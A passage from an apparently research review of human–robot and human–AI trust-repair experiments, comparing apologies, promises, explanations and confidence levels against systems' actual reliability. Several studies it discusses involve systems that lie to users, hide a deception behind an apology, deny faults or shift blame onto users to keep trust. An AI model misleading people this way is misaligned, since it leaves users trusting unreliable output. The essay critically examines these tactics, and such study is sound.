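|---|---|---|
| No message | Tested | Not tested |
| Model update message | Tested | Not tested |

If trust in the two missing groups were equally low after ten more pictures, the message would be fairly harmless, because people who believed it would soon find out that it was false. If trust stayed higher in the group that had read the message, then the message would have helped people recognise a real improvement but also made them slower to notice when there was none. Pareek and colleagues' results are compatible with either outcome.

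Some participants kept checking how well the AI performed. One forgave the AI after its apology but lost trust in it again when it failed to recognise a cow. Another, who had read about the update, said the AI also seemed to be doing better. Others needed less persuading, including one who trusted it "almost completely again" after hearing about technical improvements. Group averages don't show how many participants kept checking and how many needed less persuading.

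The timing of the trust rating adds another uncertainty. Participants gave it after the third phase, when they had already read the message and seen ten more answers. A rating straight after the message would have shown how much the message alone raised trust, and a later one would have shown whether the AI's performance supported the increase.

### Apologies to civilians and soldiers

In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) showed 64 civilians and 65 members of the Dutch armed forces first-person videos of house searches. A small drone flew ahead and gave advice on each of three floors. It correctly warned of an obstacle on the first floor. On the second it reported that the way was clear, but the viewer then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. For half of the participants, the drone then blamed a faulty camera signal or faulty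 object detection and said it was sorry for putting them in danger. The other half received no message. Participants gave their last trust rating after hearing the drone's advice for the third floor but before learning whether it was correct, so the drone's performance on that floor could not affect the rating.

Among civilians, trust on a six-point scale rose by 0.80 after the drone apologised and by 0.34 when it stayed silent. The apology therefore added 0.46, and more than two fifths of the rise would probably have happened without it. Kox and colleagues suggest that each further moment without danger may have reassured people. Comparing only the final ratings would have exaggerated the effect, because the apology group finished 0.74 higher but had already been 0.29 higher before the apology.

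Among soldiers, the apology had no statistically significant effect. Some of them said afterwards that "I was wrong" is normal to say in the military but "I am sorry" is not. This may explain the result, but a significant effect in one sample and a non-significant one in another do not prove that the two groups responded differently. The soldiers' trust also recovered quickly. Averaged over everyone in each sample, soldiers regained 49% of the trust they had lost, and civilians regained 33%.

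The drone had been right once and wrong once, and the outcome of its third piece of advice was unknown. That record is not enough to establish how much trust it deserved, so the experiment shows that an apology can raise civilians' trust but not whether their trust should have risen. Kox and colleagues write that maximising trust is not a goal in itself, and that trust based on a machine's human-like features may be misplaced.

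Their other manipulation was closer to a test of calibration. Each participant watched two searches with different drones, one of which gave a confidence level with its advice, such as "70% certainty" that the way was clear. Civilians trusted the two drones equally before the mistake, but afterwards their trust was 0.43 points higher in the drone that gave confidence levels. That is reasonable if the percentages are accurate, because the drone had indicated it might be wrong. If only half of its "70%" reports are correct, the figure misleads people, just as an empty apology would. Checking the percentages would take many more reports than the three in each search.

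### A robot dog with a sad face

In the December 2025 study *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building and, in a separate task, counted the bricks left in storage. It succeeded and then failed at each task. It showed a glad face after a success, and after a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The study had no comparison group in which the robot stayed silent.

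The recovery share was 44% for fetching and 38% for counting. Every participant saw the sad face, so some of this recovery might have happened without it, as it did for the civilians whose drone stayed silent.

The result also depends on which earlier level of trust counts as the goal. For the fetching task, trust rose to 65.6 out of 100 after the apology. That was less than halfway back to the 76.5 recorded just before the failure, but slightly above the starting level of 65.3. Neither level is clearly the correct goal, because the starting level was based on a short document about the robot and the level before the failure on a single delivery.

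Participants in this study were asked how often the robot would behave in a certain way, so those who agreed that it was reliable were estimating that it would be reliable 61–80% of the time. This makes the ratings of competence and consistency easier to compare with the robot's reliability than most trust scores are. In the fetching task, these ratings fell to the low 50s after one success and one failure, close to the robot's success rate of 50%. The apology then raised them to the low 60s, although participants had seen no new performance to justify the change. The higher ratings may still have been correct, because two attempts are too few to establish how reliable the robot was.

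Ratings of the robot's warmth, which also count towards the overall trust score, responded more strongly and reached the high 70s.

### When the explanation matters more than the apology

In the 2025 experiment with explosives, participants did not regain their belief in the partner's benevolence or integrity when they learned that it had knowingly taken the quickest route. Kox and colleagues conclude that violations caused by choices are harder to repair than those caused by errors.

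The participants may have understood what they heard. Their partner would accept danger to save time, and would presumably do so again unless somebody changed its priorities. Kox and colleagues note that a robot's choices ultimately embody its developers' intentions and preferences, so an apology from the robot would not change them. People who put safety first are right to have less trust in such a partner's concern for their safety. The failure to restore trust may therefore have left the participants' trust better calibrated.

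An online experiment shows how far presentation can raise trust. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025), Chen, Luo and Yin asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil supplements and receiving advice that conflicted with what they already believed. The AI then responded to the failure in one of eight ways. It blamed itself for retrieving inaccurate information or the user for providing too little. It also gave detailed advice or emotional reassurance, and it appeared as a human-like doctor or an ordinary chat window.

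Chen and colleagues adopt an earlier definition of trust repair as any rise in trust after the violation, and of complete repair as a return to the level before it. By that definition, the repair was partial. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.35 to 3.19 and then rose to 3.88, recovering 32% of the loss. But participants gave the first rating before they had received any advice from this doctor, so complete repair would have meant trusting it as much after a known failure as they had with no experience of it.

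The best and worst responses both blamed the user:

| Blame | Support | Appearance | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Emotional | Human-like | 4.38 |
| AI | Emotional | Human-like | 4.13 |
| AI | Detailed advice | Chat window | 4.11 |
| User | Detailed advice | Chat window | 3.36 |

People trusted the AI doctor a full point more when it had a human face and gave a caring message than when it gave detailed advice in a chat window, even though it blamed the user in both cases. Neither a face nor sympathy makes medical advice more accurate, whereas the detailed response at least gave people a recommended dose and links they could check. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI doctors can adapt their emotional support to the cause of a failure and need not always take full responsibility. That would be reasonable if the user really had left something out, but if the AI had made the mistake,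 following this suggestion would help it shift the blame without losing trust.

This experiment also had no group without a repair message, and people may react differently when their own health is at stake. The comparison between the eight responses still shows that trust can vary considerably with features that don't affect the quality of the advice.

The conflict between restoring trust and informing people is clearest in experiments on deception. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Rogers, Webber and Howard had participants drive a friend to hospital in a simulation. A robotic assistant advised them to keep to the speed limit, saying there were police ahead. At the end of the drive, participants learned that there had been no police. The assistant then responded in different ways, some of which admitted the deception. A simple "I'm sorry" that did not admit it restored the most trust.

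The apology that restored the most trust did not admit the deception. People who heard it knew the warning had been false but could assume the assistant had made an ordinary error. Those who heard an admission knew the assistant was willing to lie to them. The first group therefore had a less accurate idea of what had happened, and a researcher who ranked the responses by recovered trust would recommend hiding the deception.

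How much trust the assistant deserved still depends on the contract. It lied to stop people from speeding, so they might reasonably keep trusting it to care about their safety but not to tell the truth. An overall trust score cannot show whether they made that distinction.

### Why the results are mixed

Small samples and different kinds of failure could account for much of the disagreement between studies. In *A Theoretical Model to Explain Mixed Effects of Trust Repair Strategies in Autonomous Systems*, Pak and Rovira offer a psychological explanation based on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. According to this theory, people who are able and motivated to think about a message judge its content (the central route), while people who are busy, tired or uninterested rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems sincere (the peripheral route).

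On this account, no repair strategy works best in every situation. An apology may be enough for someone who is barely paying attention, but someone thinking hard about the failure will want to know what went wrong. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes the same division between central strategies, which give detailed and relevant information, and peripheral ones, which give simpler, less relevant information that people can process quickly.

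Several results are consistent with this. The five students with the most negative attitudes to robots lost even more trust when the robot dog first apologised, and several of the pessimists said that on a noisy building site they would value immediate action more than an apology. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, a message about a technical change worked better than all the messages that appealed to feelings or good intentions. The warm, human-like AI doctor did best with people who were only imagining a consultation and had little reason to examine what it said.

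But these interpretations came after the results, and the theory could also explain the opposite results. If the apology had worked better than the model update, one could say that online participants were not paying much attention. To test the theory, researchers would have to predict in advance which message would work better for whom, then vary people's motivation or ability to think about the message, for instance by giving half of them a second task at the same time.

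The two routes also do not separate good repairs from bad ones. Trust gained through a friendly face or a polished interface is equally unwarranted, but careful thought protects people only if they have accurate information to think about. The model update message gave participants a plausible reason to trust the AI again, and they could not check whether any update had taken place. A false report of this kind could mislead an attentive user more than a vague apology would.

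Matching messages to individuals could therefore improve or worsen calibration. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that people with a strong general tendency to trust were more receptive to apologies, and suggests that robots should assess this tendency to encourage people to keep working with them. But people who trust readily may already trust an unreliable robot too much. The delivery study's model estimates a person's trust in real time and how that trust responds to an apology with a promise, to short and long explanations, and to a denial. A robot could use such a model to work out how to raise someone's trust, but it would also need a good estimate of its own reliability to determine whether it should.

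## Experiments in which the system keeps failing after repair

The AI in Pareek and colleagues' experiment improved right after giving its message. Other researchers have studied robots that apologise or promise to do better and then make the same mistake again.

### A warehouse robot that is right 70% of the time

Esterwood and Robert ran several such experiments in a virtual warehouse. A robot picks ten boxes, one at a time. For each box, the participant compares its serial number with the number on a monitor, then approves or rejects it. The third, sixth and ninth boxes are wrong, so the robot is right 70% of the time whatever it says after its mistakes. They chose a rate just above 67% because earlier research had found that automation must be right more often than that to improve performance.

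Their best-known experiment of this kind is *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, which compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), 240 people took part, and Robert concluded that "after three violations and repairs, trust cannot be fully restored". *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* adds that no strategy fully repaired people's view of the robot's ability or integrity, and that denials did worst.

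The experiment can't show how much trust was lost after each mistake, because people rated the robot's trustworthiness only once. "Fully restored" must therefore mean restored to the level of some other group, presumably people whose robot made no mistakes. But a robot that brings three wrong boxes in ten is less able than a perfect one, and a message that made people rate the two equally would have caused overtrust. The experiment also can't show that trust was lost permanently, since the robot had only one more box to deliver after its third mistake.

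Two related experiments collected trust ratings just before and just after each mistake. *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) had 100 participants, with 20 in each of five groups. Four groups heard one of the four kinds of message after every mistake, and the fifth heard nothing. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) had 400 participants, with 80 in each of five groups. Three groups heard an apology, a denial or a promise, one heard nothing, and one had a robot that made no mistakes.

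| Result | First mistake | Second mistake | Third mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: extra trust lost with a silent faulty robot, compared with a perfect one | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 2022: *p*-value for an average difference between the five groups | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 2023: change in trust, compared with the change after the first mistake | – | +0.14 | +0.07 |

The first and last rows are in points on the trust scale. In 2022, each mistake by the silent robot lowered trust in it by about one point, and the messages made no statistically significant difference on average. In 2023, people lost slightly less trust after the second mistake than after the first. That result includes everyone with a faulty robot, even those who heard no messages, so it doesn't show that the messages were working better.

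The 2022 calculation also counted any rise in trust as zero. If half of a group went up by one point and half went down by one, the true average change would be zero, but this method would give an average loss of half a point. Esterwood and Robert checked that the rises as a whole were not statistically significant. Still, the method cannot show whether a message left some people trusting the robot more than they did before its mistake.

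The clearest result in 2023 came from asking participants before the task how much they thought the robot could have feelings. The higher they rated this, the better their trust held up after an apology, and the link was significantly stronger than when the robot stayed silent. The robot made the same mistakes for everyone, so this extra trust had nothing to do with its reliability.

Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to see robots as conscious, but they recognise that this may be deceptive. They warn that if a robot can't do better, an effective repair will lead people to trust it when they shouldn't.

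Researchers still use the simulator to look for more effective apologies. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test whether a joke helps after minor errors and backfires after serious ones. They will vary the apology's wording and the error's severity, but not the robot's reliability.

### Fading repair as learning

Esterwood and Robert expected repair strategies to become less effective with each mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes this decline as an established result, but the warehouse experiments offer little support for it. *Three Strikes* had no ratings from after the first or second mistake. In the 2023 data, allowing the effect of each message to change from one mistake to the next did not significantly improve the statistical model (*p* = 0.29), though a small decline or a small improvement is still possible.

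The 2022 results were less regular. People with positive attitudes to robots responded better to promises, but only after the second mistake. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people were still calibrating their trust after the first mistake, had made up their minds by the second and were recalibrating after the third. This is possible, but they didn't ask people how reliable the robot seemed, and with 20 people per group the pattern could easily be due to chance.

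If repair does fade, it may be because people are learning. The table shows how the estimate of the robot's reliability should change for someone who hears no messages and starts with a belief of Beta(2, 1), as if they had already seen the robot succeed twice and fail once.

| Mistake | Estimate before | Estimate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (box 3) | 80% | 67% | 13 points |
| Second (box 6) | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
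| Third (box 9) | 73% | 67% | 6 points |

After the tenth box, the estimate is 69%, which is almost exactly right, but it never returns to 80%. A researcher who used 80% as the goal would say that trust had recovered by 63% after the first mistake and by only 45% after the second, so this sensible person would seem harder to win back the second time. A researcher who compared each recovery with the level just before the latest mistake would get 63% and then 73%, and the same person would seem easier to win back.

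People can also learn how much to believe the messages. Suppose a participant knows that the robot has been right 70% of the time, and thinks there is a 50% chance that its promise to do better will raise this to 95%. After the first promise, they should expect it to be right 82.5% of the time. The robot then gets two boxes right and one wrong, which is over three times as likely if the promise was false. When it promises again, the participant should see only a 23% chance that the promise is true, and after a third mistake only 9%.

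| Promise | Chance that it is true | Expected reliability | Rise above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 82.5% | 12.5 points |
| Second | 23% | 75.9% | 5.9 points |
| Third | 9% | 72.2% | 2.2 points |

As the robot keeps failing, its promise loses most of its effect, and the participant's expectation gets closer to the truth with each failure. This fading may be desirable if the robot hasn't improved, and the same may be true of the small average effect in the meta-analysis that Hindi reported.

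There are less favourable explanations. In the University of Michigan School of Information's account of *Three Strikes*, Esterwood worries that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may never get the chance to show it, and Robert worries that people will work around the robot. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that the mistakes may also come too close together for trust to recover in between. In the warehouse, people saw only two correct boxes between mistakes.

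These explanations predict different things if the robot becomes reliable after its third message. People who have been learning should gradually trust it more as it gets more boxes right. People who have given up on it would stay suspicious or stop using it. If the mistakes had come too fast, a longer run of good work should help, even if the robot later failed at the same overall rate. The warehouse experiments end too early to distinguish between these explanations.

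### Broken and empty promises

Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, compared several kinds of apology in an online study of a robot whose physical actions repeatedly failed to match its words. Some apologies included a warning or a promise. People's trust fell significantly when the robot broke a promise, compared with when it gave a general apology.

Whether that reaction was fair depends on what people had stopped trusting. A broken promise is good evidence that the robot's promises are worthless, so people should believe its next one less. But once they have seen the failure, the broken promise gives them little more evidence about how often the robot will fail. Two people who have watched the same failures should therefore reach similar estimates of the robot's reliability, even if only one of them heard a promise. If the person who heard it gives a much lower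 estimate, they may be punishing the robot for misleading them.

A questionnaire can help by measuring judgements of ability, integrity and benevolence separately. *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs* reports preliminary results in which promises from a self-driving unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) helped repair people's view of its benevolence but not of its ability or integrity. This response is sensible because a promise expresses good intentions but doesn't make the vehicle drive better.

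Sometimes it is unclear whether a robot has broken its promise. The warehouse robot promised to get the right box "next time", and the next box was always right, but the mistake came two boxes later. Whether participants saw the promise as broken depended on whether they took it literally or expected lasting improvement.

Albayram, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Effects of (Empty) Promises on Human-Automation Interaction and Trust Repair*, also studied promises by automated systems. An empty promise does the most lasting harm if people's trust is still high after they have had time to see that nothing has changed, because they have then given the promise more weight than what they saw.

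### A cooking robot that admits its mistakes

A repair message can still be useful when the system fails repeatedly. In *What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023), people cooked two pretend recipes with a robot arm that passed them the ingredients. The arm made one mistake in each recipe, handing over a mushroom instead of sausage or zucchini instead of spinach, and soon afterwards passed the correct ingredient.

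For some participants the robot acted as a supervisor, giving step-by-step instructions and choosing when to pass each ingredient. For others it was a subordinate that said it was still learning and waited for them to ask for ingredients by name. The robot said nothing about its mistake during the first recipe. During the second, three seconds after the mistake, it said, "Oops. I think I made a mistake," and then either promised to do better or explained that its vision system sometimes confused foods of the same colour.

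After each recipe, participants filled in a 40-item trust questionnaire, which Karli and colleagues scored from 0 to 100. Trust rose by an average of 9.15 points among those who heard the promise and 4.47 among those who heard the explanation, although the robot made one mistake in each recipe. Trust rose by 9.93 points with the supervisor and 3.82 with the subordinate.

Karli and colleagues measured over-reliance directly by recording whether people cooked with the wrong ingredient. Nobody did so in 35 trials with the subordinate robot, while people working with the supervisor robot did so in 9 of 30. Eight of those nine cases came in the first recipe, before the robot had begun to admit its mistakes. This pattern does not suggest growing overtrust, even though a rise in trust without a fall in the error rate looks like a step towards it.

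| Supervisor robot | Trials | Wrong ingredient used |
|---|---|---|
| First recipe, no message | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Second recipe, with message | 15 | 1 (7%) |

In four of the nine cases, people hadn't noticed the mistake. In the other five, they commented on it (one asked "what if it is wrong") but used the ingredient anyway. A prompt admission alerts people who have missed the mistake and reassures those who are hesitating that they were right to doubt the robot. Nobody used a wrong ingredient during or after the robot's message. The one case in the second recipe happened before the robot spoke.

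Trust can therefore rise while people's behaviour improves, because the questionnaire measures trust in the robot in general and the admission concerns a particular ingredient. Someone may think better of a robot for admitting a mistake and, because of the same admission, put down the mushroom it has just handed them.

Some of the extra trust may be justified if people trust the robot to help them make the dish correctly, because a robot that reports its mistakes is more useful for that than one that makes just as many and stays silent. If it handed over one wrong ingredient in ten, then at the rates in the table, a wrong ingredient would end up in the dish about 5% of the time without a warning and 0.7% with one. The extra trust is not justified if people trust the robot always to hand over the right ingredient, since it was no better at that in the second recipe than in the first.

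In the experiment, however, the researchers had programmed both the mistakes and the admissions. A real robot would have to detect its own mistakes quickly. If it detected only half of them, it could make people less careful about the rest, since they might take its silence to mean nothing was wrong.

The explanation raised trust less than the promise but was more useful, because it told people to check foods of similar colours. The promise gave them nothing to check, and the session ended before they could see whether the robot kept it. One participant said a promise would work only the "first few times".

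The order of the recipes makes the effect of speaking up uncertain. The silent recipe always came first, and no group cooked a second recipe with a silent robot. By the second recipe, everyone had seen the robot make a mistake, and the researchers had asked them whether it had made any. That question could have made people more careful, and practice could have raised their trust, so the evidence that either message is better than none is weak. The comparison between the promise and the explanation is more reliable because both groups followed the same order.

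Karli and colleagues also analysed only 33 people, after excluding one who had missed the robot's mistakes and five who had worked with the supervisor robot but didn't see it as a supervisor. Those five may have been the least likely to obey it, so excluding them could have exaggerated how often people follow such a robot.

Authority may not be the only reason for the difference between the two roles. People with the subordinate robot had just asked for "sausage" aloud, which would make a mushroom easy to notice. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that users may also have assumed the expert-sounding supervisor was always correct.

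*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends that a robot that keeps failing should ask a person to confirm its work or switch to a safer way of operating. Like spoken warnings, these measures can prevent over-reliance, and they protect people whether or not their trust has recovered.

### Following a robot in an emergency

*When Robots Say No* summarises an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot that had failed earlier tried to regain people's trust and guide them out of a building in a simulated emergency. Fewer people followed the robot when it gave its message after the failure than when it gave it during the emergency. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) similarly reports that promises, apologies and extra information can work if the timing is right.

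"Work" here means that people followed the robot. The well-timed message could have saved their lives if the robot knew the way out, or killed them if it was still lost. A message given during the emergency reaches people when they most need guidance and are least able to judge it. They may also follow the robot without trusting it much, as a lost driver might follow a navigation app.

To judge such a message, researchers would have to compare how often the robot led people to a usable exit with how often they would have found one alone. They would also need some trials in which people could see a safer route than the robot's. Following the robot in those trials would be over-reliance, while following it in the others might be the best choice.

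### Comparing trust with reliability afterwards

A robot with a fixed, known success rate gives researchers a benchmark, but they can use it only if they also measure something they can compare with that rate.

| Experiment | Robot's performance | Trust ratings | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three Strikes* | 70% right | Once | Which group trusted the robot more |
| 2022 and 2023 warehouse studies | 70% right | Before and after each mistake | How trust changed, but not whether it was too high |
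| Cooking robot | One mistake per recipe | After each recipe | Whether people used wrong ingredients |
| Delivery robot | 75% successful | After each trial | Whether people relied on the robot too often |

Participants in the warehouse studies lost a point whenever they approved a wrong box, so the simulator must have recorded each instance of over-reliance, but the analyses in both papers use only the trust ratings.

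*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* offers the most complete comparison. It analyzes data from 16 people, who each decided 60 times whether to let a hospital robot deliver medicine on its own or to steer it themselves. On its own, the robot had a 75% chance of success every time, regardless of what it had said after earlier failures. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering earned 30.

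Sending the robot alone therefore earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, 17.5 fewer than steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. Someone who knew its success rate and cared only about points should never have sent it alone. But steering took effort that the score didn't reflect, so sending the robot alone sometimes may have been reasonable.

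The paper's statistical model sorts people into high-trust and low-trust states, mainly by their choices. In the high-trust state, people always sent the robot alone on deliveries to a single room, and in the low-trust state they did so about half the time. Judged by the points, people relied on the robot too much even in the low-trust state.

The model also estimates how likely high trust was to survive a failure, depending on which of four kinds of message the robot gave afterward. From those estimates, one can calculate how long people would keep sending the robot alone on single-room deliveries if it gave the same message after every failure, and how much worse they would do than if they steered it.

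| Message after each failure | Chance that high trust survives | Average deliveries before trust drops | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 33 | 580 |
| Short explanation | 83% | 24 | 410 |
| Long explanation | 74% | 15 | 270 |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 12 | 210 |

Messages that protected trust better would have led participants to lose more points. A ranking by trust alone would put denial first, although the paper advises against using denial to hide a robot's fault. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few participants, but the loss from relying on the robot follows directly from its success rate and the scoring rules.

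After a failed delivery, the long explanation had a 10% chance of restoring trust that was already low, compared with 4% for the apology and promise and none for the other two. One version of the explanation said that a staff member had cleaned a smudged camera and that the mistake wouldn't happen again. But the success rate stayed at 75%, and the next delivery came from a robot with a different name, so there was no reason to expect the clean lens to help. A successful delivery had a 21% chance of restoring trust, but one success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that fails a quarter of the time still succeeds on most of its deliveries.

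## Experiments that change how reliable the system is

If a robot succeeds 75% of the time throughout an experiment, researchers can tell whether people rely on it too much, but not whether they would notice if it got worse or an engineer fixed it. To find that out, researchers have to vary the robot's reliability and measure how much trust or reliance changes with it, which is the slope. They can give different people robots of differing reliability, or change one robot's performance partway through.

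### A robot that gets worse during the task

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues had people take a real robot through a slalom course. Participants could drive the robot with some help or let it drive itself, though in autonomous mode it sometimes turned the wrong way. The course and a secondary task kept them so busy that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. In some runs, the robot became temporarily less reliable near the start, in the middle or near the end.

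These drops affected participants' trust, as well as when and how often they switched modes. But their trust depended more on what they had done themselves than on how the robot had performed.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues looked more closely at the runs in which reliability dropped. After each wrong turn, participants heard a warning with the number of wrong turns so far. Only 39 of their 400 mode switches were responses to a warning. Among participants who did respond, those who had let more warnings build up trusted the robot less (correlation −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42).

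Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way of driving. A simpler explanation is that people who used autonomous mode more would have heard more warnings, because the robot's reliability fell in that mode. Either way, a study that recorded only how much people used the robot would have missed their loss of trust.

In a follow-up with 12 people, Desai and colleagues measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) note in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* that an early drop in reliability lowered trust much more than a later one. This isn't necessarily an overreaction, since people had seen little of the robot's driving when the early drop came.

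### How many outcomes it takes to notice a change

Even a perfect observer needs time to detect a change in reliability. Suppose someone knows that a system's success rate was *r*₁ and may now be *r*₂, and sees every outcome from the moment of the change. If the change is real, each outcome adds, on average, this much evidence for it:

evidence per outcome = *r*₂ ln(*r*₂ ÷ *r*₁) + (1 − *r*₂) ln((1 − *r*₂) ÷ (1 − *r*₁))

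Dividing ln 20, or about 3.0, by this number gives roughly how many outcomes the observer needs before the evidence favours the change by 20 to 1.

| Change in reliability | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 4 |
| 90% to 60% | 10 |
| 60% to 90% | 13 |
| 99% to 95% | 73 |
| 80% to 70% | 106 |

A clinic that used a system five times a day would need about three weeks to notice the change in the last row, assuming the staff learned each time whether the system had been right. Real users would usually take longer because they don't know when to start counting or which two rates to compare.

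The table fits Lucas and colleagues' conclusion that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. In Bruder and Welch's *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes in a Sequential Binary Task* (2024), people in virtual reality watched a robotic arm whose reliability changed and, as the title indicates, found the changes hard to perceive and understand. An experiment with 15 or 20 cases can therefore test whether people notice a large change, but it would be unfair to call them badly calibrated for missing a small one.

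### Trust when performance recovers

People also have to notice when a system improves, which researchers have studied less than failures. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2012) had 12 people drive a small robot through a floor maze while it displayed directions on a tablet. The robot's advice was excellent on the first run. On the next two runs, it sent them once on a long detour and once into a dead end or a loop. On the last run, its advice was excellent again.

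Average trust fell during the bad runs and rose again in the last one, although the robot never apologised. These changes were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 12 people. Several participants gave the robot 10 out of 10 after the first run, but none did after the last, which is reasonable given the robot's record.

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette (2026) had people watch a robot fail or succeed, then bet on either the robot or a coin toss. Successes restored the robot's perceived reliability, and a success right after a failure improved people's view of the robot as much as a success with no failure before it. People therefore seem willing to count new evidence in a robot's favour soon after it fails. The bet is also a good measure because it reflects a judgement about probability. It shows whether someone thinks the robot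 is more likely than not to succeed, though not whether they expect it to succeed 60% or 95% of the time.

In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues compared people's trust in a virtual agent with its record as that record changed. Eighty people searched for disaster victims in a simple computer game with the agent, RescueBot, which warned them three times about approaching rain. The first warning was right. The second was wrong, and RescueBot then explained its mistake and said it was "really sorry". The third was right again. Participants rated their trust after each outcome, when RescueBot had been right 100%, 50% and 67% of the time.

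The four groups differed in how much they depended on RescueBot. In one group, either partner could do everything alone. In another, each partner had separate jobs. In the third, working together was optional but faster, and in the fourth, the partners had to do everything together.

| Type of teamwork | Trust after first advice (1–5) | After mistake and apology | After third advice | Recovery share | Correlation with RescueBot's record |
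|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 67% | 0.42 |
| Separate jobs | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 59% | 0.40 |
| Joint work optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 38% | 0.60 |
| Joint work required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 64% | 0.69 |

Trust stayed significantly below its initial level in the two groups that worked jointly. It also correlated more strongly with RescueBot's record, so Verhagen and colleagues conclude that these groups were better calibrated. The stronger correlation is evidence of better resolution, because it means that trust rose and fell more consistently with the record. Like a slope, it doesn't show whether trust was at the right level.

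Recovery shares are more useful here than usual. They have no units, so we can compare them directly with the recovery that the evidence supports, if the points on the trust scale are evenly spaced. Someone with no expectations about RescueBot, whose belief starts at Beta(1, 1), should estimate its reliability at 67%, then 50%, then 60%, so their recovery share should be 60%. Someone who starts at Beta(8, 2) should recover only 28%. Three of the four groups came close to 60%, so one more correct warning could account for their whole recovery. Every group heard the apology, so the experiment can't show whether it added anything.

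Trust can also rise without any improvement in performance. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which an automated system kept developing faults. Trust reached its lowest point only after six trials and then gradually recovered, although the faults continued. Participants may have got used to the faults. They may also have learned to work around them, in which case they had good reason to trust that the system would help them finish the job. Asking participants how many faults they expected in the next trial would have helped separate these explanations.

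Lewis and colleagues also report that when one subsystem developed a fault, people lost trust in other functions that the same subsystem controlled, but not in independent or similar subsystems. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and it is a sensible response to a local fault. In the drone experiment, by contrast, one faulty drone made people distrust three perfect ones, perhaps because four drones look more like copies of the same machine.

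### Telling people which reports to doubt

In one experiment, Wang, Pynadath and Hill varied both a robot's ability and what it told people. They analysed results from 140 people recruited online, who each searched simulated towns with a robot scout on three missions. The robot said whether each building was safe, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before entering. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant searching the whole town again.

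Half of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so about one in six of their reports wrongly called a dangerous building safe. Some robots gave only their verdict. Others added what each sensor had detected, or a confidence level such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." When a faulty robot made a mistake, its sensors disagreed, so its confidence dropped.

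The published averages are enough to estimate how often people followed right and wrong reports. If *r* is the robot's reliability,

share of reports followed = *r* × right reports followed + (1 − *r*) × wrong reports followed

correct decisions = *r* × right reports followed + (1 − *r*) × wrong reports rejected

Solving these equations for the faulty robot gives the last two columns of the table. The values are approximate because restarting a town changed which buildings people saw.

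| What the faulty robot added | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Reports followed | Correct decisions | Right reports followed | Wrong reports followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 74% | 72% | 78% | 57% |
| What its sensors detected | 6.07 | 82% | 87% | 91% | 34% |
| Its confidence | 6.15 | 85% | 92% | 96% | 28% |

When the robots gave only verdicts, people trusted the perfect one much more than the faulty one (6.39 compared with 4.31). When both gave confidence levels, the ratings were almost identical, at 6.18 and 6.15. People who heard the confidence levels were much better at judging individual reports, following more of the faulty robot's right reports and only half as many of its wrong ones. Trust ratings alone would make the confidence levels look harmful, because they raised ratings of the faulty robot to about the same level as ratings of the perfect one.

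Wang and colleagues acknowledge that higher trust in a faulty robot may look like a problem, and suggest that people trusted it more because it was more useful. Whether people were right to do so depends on the contract, meaning what they trusted the robot to do. When the robots gave confidence levels, people made the correct decision 92% of the time with the faulty robot and 88% with the perfect one. The faulty robot therefore deserved about as much trust as the perfect one for helping people get through the town safely, but less for judging whether buildings were safe. Each person worked with only one robot, so nobody could compare the two.

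Showing confidence levels may also make people's decisions worse when the robot is always right. People decided correctly 93% of the time when this robot gave only its verdict, compared with 88% when it added its confidence. The difference was not statistically significant, but a low confidence level could well lead someone to reject a correct report.

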